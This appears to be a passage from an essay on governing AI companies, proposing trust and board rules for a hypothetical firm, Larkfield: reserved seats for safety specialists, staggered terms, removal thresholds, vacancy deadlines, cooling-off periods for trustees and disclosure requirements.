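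Several recent proposals would give safety a fixed place in a company's governance. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Carter's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a new type of Delaware company, adapted from the German two-board system, with one board for management and one for technical oversight. The law would also require AI systems to pass set checkpoints during development. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body outside the company, with seats for different fields, including AI safety.

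The best argument for reserved seats is that boards face a different urgent need at almost every vacancy. This year Larkfield wants a director who can negotiate for computing power, and next year it wants one who knows Congress. Each choice is sensible, but a board that fills seats this way can lose its last safety specialist without deciding that it doesn't need one. A reserved seat requires the board to replace that person with another safety specialist.

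A specialist is also useful beyond casting one vote. Colleagues who can't judge the hospital finding themselves may follow someone who can. A specialist also knows which outside expert to call and which tests a report should have included, and worried employees would have an obvious director to talk to.

Reserving a board seat for a safety specialist may not protect the mission, because somebody has to decide who counts as a specialist. A company that wants fast releases can choose a distinguished researcher who agrees with it and still claim to have followed the rule. The field is small, and many of its members have worked for AI developers or may want to. Other directors may also come to see safety as the specialist's job and pay less attention to it themselves.

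Calling a body a board doesn't make it independent, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the Emirati company G42 half marks for having people who can advise and challenge management about risk. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of its chief responsible AI officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel. They probably understand the risks well, but they are executives and may find it hard to refuse a chief executive who wants to release a model.

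The case for reserving some seats for specialists seems stronger, as long as they remain a minority and qualify through past work. Larkfield could require them to have led tests of a dangerous system or published original work on AI risks, and let an outside institution choose at least one of them. Two specialists would be better than one, because the other directors would struggle to catch a lone specialist's mistakes. Each specialist should be able to order tests and hire experts without a majority's permission. The criteria also need a review every few years, since overseeing the most dangerous models of 2035 may require a biologist.

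A safety committee alone would not be enough, because its members may have no background in machine learning, as at Anthropic. Carter's second board would have much more authority, but someone would also have to choose its members and their successors, and they could also drift from the safety mission.

### How fast should control be able to change?

Suppose, as at Anthropic, that five trustees elect four of a company's seven directors. If the trustees decide by simple majority and can choose all four directors freely, any three of them can decide who controls the board. Now suppose the chief executive's favourite candidates start winning every vacancy on the trust. The length of trustees' terms determines how soon those candidates take over:

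| Year | Seats won if all terms end yearly | Seats won if one five-year term ends each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |

The trust's majority can change in one year under the first rule, but it takes three years under the second if nobody resigns and nobody can remove a trustee early. During that time, the remaining trustees may notice what is happening, and the chief executive may leave.

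Directors' terms can add further delay. If the four directors also serve staggered four-year terms, and the trust can't dismiss them early, the new trustees choose their first director in year three and their fourth in year six. But if the board was already splitting four to three, one new director could change the result.

Resignations shorten all these periods. If one extra trustee leaves in the first year, the new group gains its majority in the second. Five people left Anthropic's trust in about three years, so staggered terms might have done little to slow a change of control there. If each replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, later vacancies at least stay on schedule.

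The same delay protects a bad majority. Suppose three of the five trustees no longer care about safety, but an academy that does care now fills every vacancy. With yearly terms, the academy can replace all three at the next election. With staggered terms, it needs to replace only one of them to restore a majority that cares about safety, but it has to wait until year three if the terms of the two trustees who still care end first.

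If sitting trustees choose their own successors, staggered terms do even less to dislodge a bad majority. On a five-member board, a majority of three would fill every vacancy, including those left by its two critics. But the critics could stay longer with staggered five-year terms, and might keep asking questions for years, whereas yearly terms would let the majority drop both at once.

Large American companies have mostly given up staggered boards, which were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers. KSL notes that annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy. A mission-driven company may want less of that responsiveness, but it still needs a way to replace failing directors. A sensible compromise is to stagger the trustees' terms, so that the trust changes slowly, and let a majority of trustees replace directors at any time.

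Term limits involve a similar trade-off. Long-serving trustees may grow too close to managers, but they remember why the company adopted a rule, while newcomers have to ask those same managers. With a single five-year term, trustees wouldn't need to please anyone to win a second. But a five-seat trust would then replace all its trustees six times in 30 years, compared with three times if everyone served ten years, and each replacement is another chance to choose badly. A ten-year limit with one re-election seems better. Nobody should be able to shorten the limit for sitting trustees, so as to avoid what happened when Magnum imposed its nine-year limit.

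Removing a trustee should be harder than electing one. If three of the five trustees can dismiss a colleague, a bare majority can get rid of its critics between elections. Requiring four votes prevents that and still lets the trust remove one person who has stopped attending meetings. Two bad trustees could block each other's removal, but they couldn't choose directors on their own.

Boards need a deadline for filling vacancies because an empty seat changes the balance of votes, as Jay Kreps's did on Anthropic's board. They also need a default for when the deadline passes. If Larkfield's seat stayed empty, people who liked the new balance could keep it by rejecting every candidate. A better default would pass the choice to another elector after, say, 90 days. If finding a good candidate takes a year, the search would have to start before the seat was empty.

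### When trustees later work for the company

A trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a later job at the company, and that hope could affect the trustee's decisions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust for a senior post at the company, though no public evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee.

Suppose a Larkfield trustee is paid $100,000 a year and sees a 5% chance of a later job worth $10 million in pay and shares. That chance is worth $500,000 on average, five times the yearly fee. It could influence the trustee even if nobody makes an offer and the trustee hardly thinks about it. They might find it slightly easier to like a candidate the chief executive likes, or leave an awkward question for the next meeting.

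A waiting period after leaving the trust weakens a trustee's hope of a job at Larkfield. If Larkfield can't hire former trustees for two years, the job may be gone by then, and so may the chief executive who would have offered it. The rule should also cover consulting work and jobs at Larkfield's main investors and suppliers, since Larkfield could arrange a reward there. Any trustee who starts talking to the company about a job should tell the other trustees at once and stop voting.

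The strongest objection is that such a rule drives away specialists. A retired banker loses nothing by promising not to work for Larkfield, but a 38-year-old safety researcher may have only a handful of possible employers. A permanent ban could leave the trust with older, richer people who know less about AI. It would also stop a thoughtful trustee from joining management and raising the same concerns there. A two-year ban would probably provide most of the benefit, and the trust could pay specialists from its endowment for part of that time.

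Larkfield could apply the same wait to people moving from the company to the trust, because a recent employee may still own shares and be loyal to former managers. A two-year rule would not have excluded Paul Christiano from OpenAI's nonprofit board, since he left the company in 2021 and joined the board in 2026.

### What should outsiders be able to see?

Aprill also told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires companies to publish so little. Even a simple appointment can confuse people. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but he is a non-voting observer at the company. An announcement should therefore state where a new member can vote, who proposed them and why the electors chose them.

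Outsiders also need to see any agreement that limits the electors' choice. In early October 2026, loops noticed that Anthropic's charter referred to an unpublished "Voting Agreement", which may or may not have bound the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Unless outsiders can read such an agreement, they can't tell whether the trustees really choose the directors.

Some disclosure would do harm. Good candidates may refuse to apply if the public will learn that the trust rejected them, and directors who expect the public to read what they say may hold the real discussion outside meetings. For a similar problem with decisions about AI systems, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting an outside supervisor read the whole record and giving the public a summary that omits the names of people who raised objections. Larkfield could handle rejected candidates the same way.

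They also argue that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is better evidence of control than the number of decisions stopped. A trust could publish a similar figure for its appointments, such as how many times a trustee's objection led it to choose someone else. A low number could mean that the trustees agree or that nobody is objecting, so the outside supervisor would still have to read the record.

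### A design for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's founders write new rules while all of them are still there. They set up a trust with five trustees, which elects four of the company's seven directors and can replace any of those four at any time. The founders choose the first trustees, and after that each seat has its own elector:

| Seat | Who fills it | First term ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (safety specialist) | The other trustees | Year 1 |
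| 2 (safety specialist) | A national academy of engineering | Year 2 |
| 3 | The other trustees | Year 3 |
| 4 | A patients' charity | Year 4 |
| 5 | Larkfield's employees, by secret ballot | Year 5 |

The order in which seats come up for a vote affects how quickly the chief executive's favourite candidates could gain a majority. If they won every vote by the trustees and the employees, they would take seat 1 in the first year, seat 3 in the third and seat 5 in the fifth, reaching a majority in five years. If those three seats came up in consecutive years, they would need only three.

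The other rules each deal with a particular failure, and each leaves something unsolved:

| Rule | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fills more than two seats | One group that has drifted chooses everyone | Two groups drift together |
| Two trustees and at least one director elected by the trust are safety specialists | Nobody notices what a report leaves out | The specialists share a blind spot |
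| Candidates work through the hospital case and describe a decision that cost them something | A polished statement wins the seat | A good record doesn't predict the next choice |
| Trustees own no shares in Larkfield, its suppliers or its rivals, and an endowment pays them | Money sways the trustees | Friendship and prestige sway them |
| Five-year terms, ten years at most | A sudden takeover, or trustees who never leave | A bad majority lasts for years |
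| Four votes to remove a trustee | A bare majority dismisses its critics | Two bad trustees protect each other |
| After 90 days the academy fills an empty seat, or the charity does if the seat is the academy's | Someone gains by leaving a seat empty | A hurried choice |
| A two-year wait before working for Larkfield | Hope of a job affects a vote | A reward elsewhere |
| Larkfield publishes reasons, vote counts and side agreements | Drift that nobody outside can see | Trustees write their reasons for show |
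| Changing these rules takes four trustees and both outside institutions | Insiders rewrite who is eligible | A bad rule is hard to repair |

The slow timetable is the design's biggest drawback. If the trustees chosen by their colleagues and by the employees have all lost interest in safety, the academy and the charity together hold only two seats. They can publish their objections and hope that the employees choose differently in year five, but they can't take control. Giving the two institutions a third seat would fix this, but it would also let them control the company's board if they were the ones who had lost interest in safety.

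The founders might reasonably drop a few of these ten rules, because a trust of five part-time members could spend its meetings on procedure and never get to the safety report. The most useful rules are probably the ones that split the seats among several electors and reserve two for specialists. The waiting period would be easier to drop, since it guards against a temptation that may affect few trustees.

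None of the rules would stop the trustees from choosing honest, well-qualified directors who look at the $3 billion and the careless competitor and decide that Larkfield should release the model. The trustees could replace those directors the next day, but only if three trustees thought the directors were wrong.
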